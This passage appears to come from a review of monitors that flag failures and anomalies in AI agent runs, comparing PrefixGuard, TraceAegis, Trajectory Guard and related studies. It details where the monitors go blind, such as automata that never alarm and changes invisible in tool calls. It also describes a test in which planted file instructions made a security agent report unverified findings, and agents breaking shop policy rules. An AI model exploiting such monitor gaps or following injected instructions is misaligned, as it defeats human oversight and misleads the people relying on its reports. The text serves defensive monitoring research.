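The monitor may partly be detecting hard tasks instead of bad behavior. Every task in the test runs also occurs in the training runs, and TerminalBench has nearly 400 runs for each of its 89 tasks. The words in the first few steps may reveal which task the agent is doing, and perhaps which agent it is. If agents nearly always fail a task, the monitor can warn at once without any sign of trouble in the run. The unlimited-horizon results on SkillsBench would fit this explanation, since on average about 80% of the run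 still remained when the alarm came. Such a warning can be valuable, but it would not carry over to tasks absent from the monitor's training runs.

### When coarse states silence the alarm

*PrefixGuard* also converts its learned events into a small finite automaton, so that people can see which path led to an alarm. The automata averaged between 5 and 32 states, depending on the benchmark and horizon, and kept about 91% of the original monitor's AUPRC. But ranking risk well was not enough to make them usable as alarms. On WebArena, the automaton never raised one at any horizon when the researchers set a separate threshold for it at 10% false alarms.

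These automata never raise an alarm because the limit on false alarms forces the threshold above every state's risk. At most 12 of the 136 successful WebArena runs in the calibration set may exceed the threshold, but the state with the highest risk appeared in 15 to 62 of those runs, depending on the automaton. Any threshold low enough to flag that state would break the limit. The original monitor avoids this because its scores are almost all different, so a threshold can fall between them. Finer states helped on SkillsBench. When the researchers raised the average automaton size from 10–14 states to 80–158, the number of automata that never raised an alarm fell from 13 of 24 to one.

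The automata proved more useful for checking explicit rules. The researchers wrote five rules based on a simulated shop's policies, such as one that lets an agent cancel an order only while it is pending, and checked 359 retail runs against them. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 broke at least one rule, as did 19 of the 94 failures. In five of those 21 successful runs, the software never rejected the offending action. A monitor that learns from final outcomes treats all 21 as examples of good behavior, so runs need separate labels for safety and success, as with ATBench.

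### Catching planted anomalies

The runs above failed without researchers causing it. Other researchers create anomalies deliberately, which lets them control what is new, but real failures may look different. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built two agents. One reads a patient's symptoms and fetches checklists from the right clinics, and the other files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they recorded 1,300 normal runs and created 300 abnormal ones.

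TraceAegis first works out which tools depend on one another. The clinic agent always looks up symptom keywords and asks for recommended departments before it fetches any checklists, but it may fetch the orthopedics and psychiatry checklists in either order. TraceAegis therefore splits a visit to both departments into two units, each with the shared first steps and one department. This avoids false alarms when a patient needs a new combination of departments, as long as each unit is familiar, but it would also hide a combination that was dangerous only as a whole.

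A language model then summarizes the normal runs into rules about content, such as that knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics. The monitor raises an alarm if a unit is new or if a familiar unit breaks its rule. Half of the abnormal runs had new sequences, such as a search for sensitive files. The other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as back pain that led to psychiatry. The table shows how many of each kind the language model DeepSeek-V3 caught when it judged the runs directly and with TraceAegis.

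| Agent and anomaly | Direct judgment | With TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, new sequence | 120 of 150 | 141 of 150 |
| Clinic, wrong content | 113 of 150 | 148 of 150 |
| Purchasing, new sequence | 143 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| Purchasing, wrong content | 84 of 150 | 130 of 150 |

The wrong-content rows show that a monitor can catch a harmful argument inside a familiar sequence of tool calls, which no automaton over tool names could do. With DeepSeek-V3, false alarms were about 3% for the clinic and 7% for purchasing. The best F1 scores with any language model were 0.965 and 0.936, respectively. But both agents follow a nearly fixed workflow, so normal behavior is easy to describe, and the researchers designed the anomalies to violate the two properties that the monitor checks. A coding agent would be much harder to monitor because it takes many one-off paths.

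Liu and colleagues also tested the method at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. The company's security testers hid instructions in a file the agent would read. In one attack, the instructions made the agent write its report before it had verified the findings. The monitor caught 132 of 140 planted changes to the agent's path. These attacks are more realistic than the clinic's, but people still planted them. Liu and colleagues also don't report a false-alarm rate for ordinary runs at the company or a lead time.

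*Trajectory Guard* also uses planted anomalies, but it compares the steps with the task. One network represents the task and another represents the sequence of steps. Training on 5,752 good runs moves each task's representation closer to that of its own sequence and away from those of other sequences. The second network also learns to reconstruct the steps. A high score can therefore mean that the steps don't suit the task or that they don't fit together.

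The language model GPT-5 created the anomalies by inserting one to three bad steps into good runs. In one telecom example, the added steps included a search for new apps in the middle of a request about roaming charges and a phone upgrade. The F1 score was 0.88 on one dataset and 0.94 on the other. The score fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of more than ten, because the network has to compress every run, however long, into a list of the same length. Agents now often run for hundreds of steps, so this weakness matters more than one would expect from the average score.

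The monitor learned only from good runs, but its threshold came from a validation set that also contained anomalies made by GPT-5, so the threshold reflected some advance information about the kind of anomaly in the test.

Two further tests used outside data. The monitor flagged 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 real failures from Who&When, a collection of logs from teams of agents. The Who&When result is the only one in this group from naturally occurring failures. But neither set has any normal runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100% on both. The logs also come from systems unlike those in the training data, so the monitor may have flagged them for their unfamiliar format rather than for the failures.

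Checking one run took about 32 milliseconds, compared with more than half a second for language models acting as judges. That is fast enough to check a complete plan and give a warning before the agent carries out the first step. However, many agents choose each step only after reading the last result, so they have no complete plan to check.

### When the model, the tasks or the tools change

Developers often replace the language model inside an agent and keep everything else. Cho and colleagues studied such replacements using customer-service runs from four models released in early 2025, all doing the same tasks with the same tools. They fitted an automaton and a failure classifier to one model's runs and tested them on another's.

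| Tasks | Steps still familiar with another model | Failure AUROC, same model | Failure AUROC, another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 96.2% | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Retail | 97.2% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Telecom | 99.0% | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The automata transferred well between models, which suggests that the tools and tasks shape the order of steps more than the model does. Still, 3.8% of steps were unfamiliar, which is a high rate for an alarm. If such steps occurred at random, about 54% of 20-step airline runs would contain at least one, and most would probably be harmless. An automaton fitted to all four models' runs accepted every step in them, so adding some of the new model's runs to the log should remove most of these alarms. The failure classifier transferred less well, and its AUROC fell to 0.54 for the worst pair of models on retail tasks.

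A change of tools has a much larger effect on the automaton. When Cho and colleagues replayed the runs of one dataset through the automaton of another, no more than 51% of the steps were familiar on average. This detects unfamiliar data perfectly, as they report, but it also means that a developer who gave an agent new tools would get an alarm on every run. The failure classifier transferred better between datasets. After training on SWE-smith, it reached an AUROC of 0.72 on SWE-agent, compared with 0.78 after training on SWE-agent itself. Both datasets consist of coding tasks, so the same problems, such as repeated editing errors, may predict failure in each.

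Huang and colleagues state that they haven't measured how well their monitor works on unseen tasks and agents. Including 39 models doesn't provide that measurement, because they split the runs without holding out any task or model for testing.

The hardest change to detect may be one that leaves the agent's calls unchanged. Suppose a developer accidentally connects the agent's database tool to the live customer records instead of a test copy. The agent sends the same commands in the same order, so neither tool names nor arguments reveal the difference. A world model that predicted each tool's reply might detect the mistake when a routine cleanup removed 40,000 rows instead of the usual 12, but only after the rows were gone. None of the monitors in these four works predicts the content of replies in this way.
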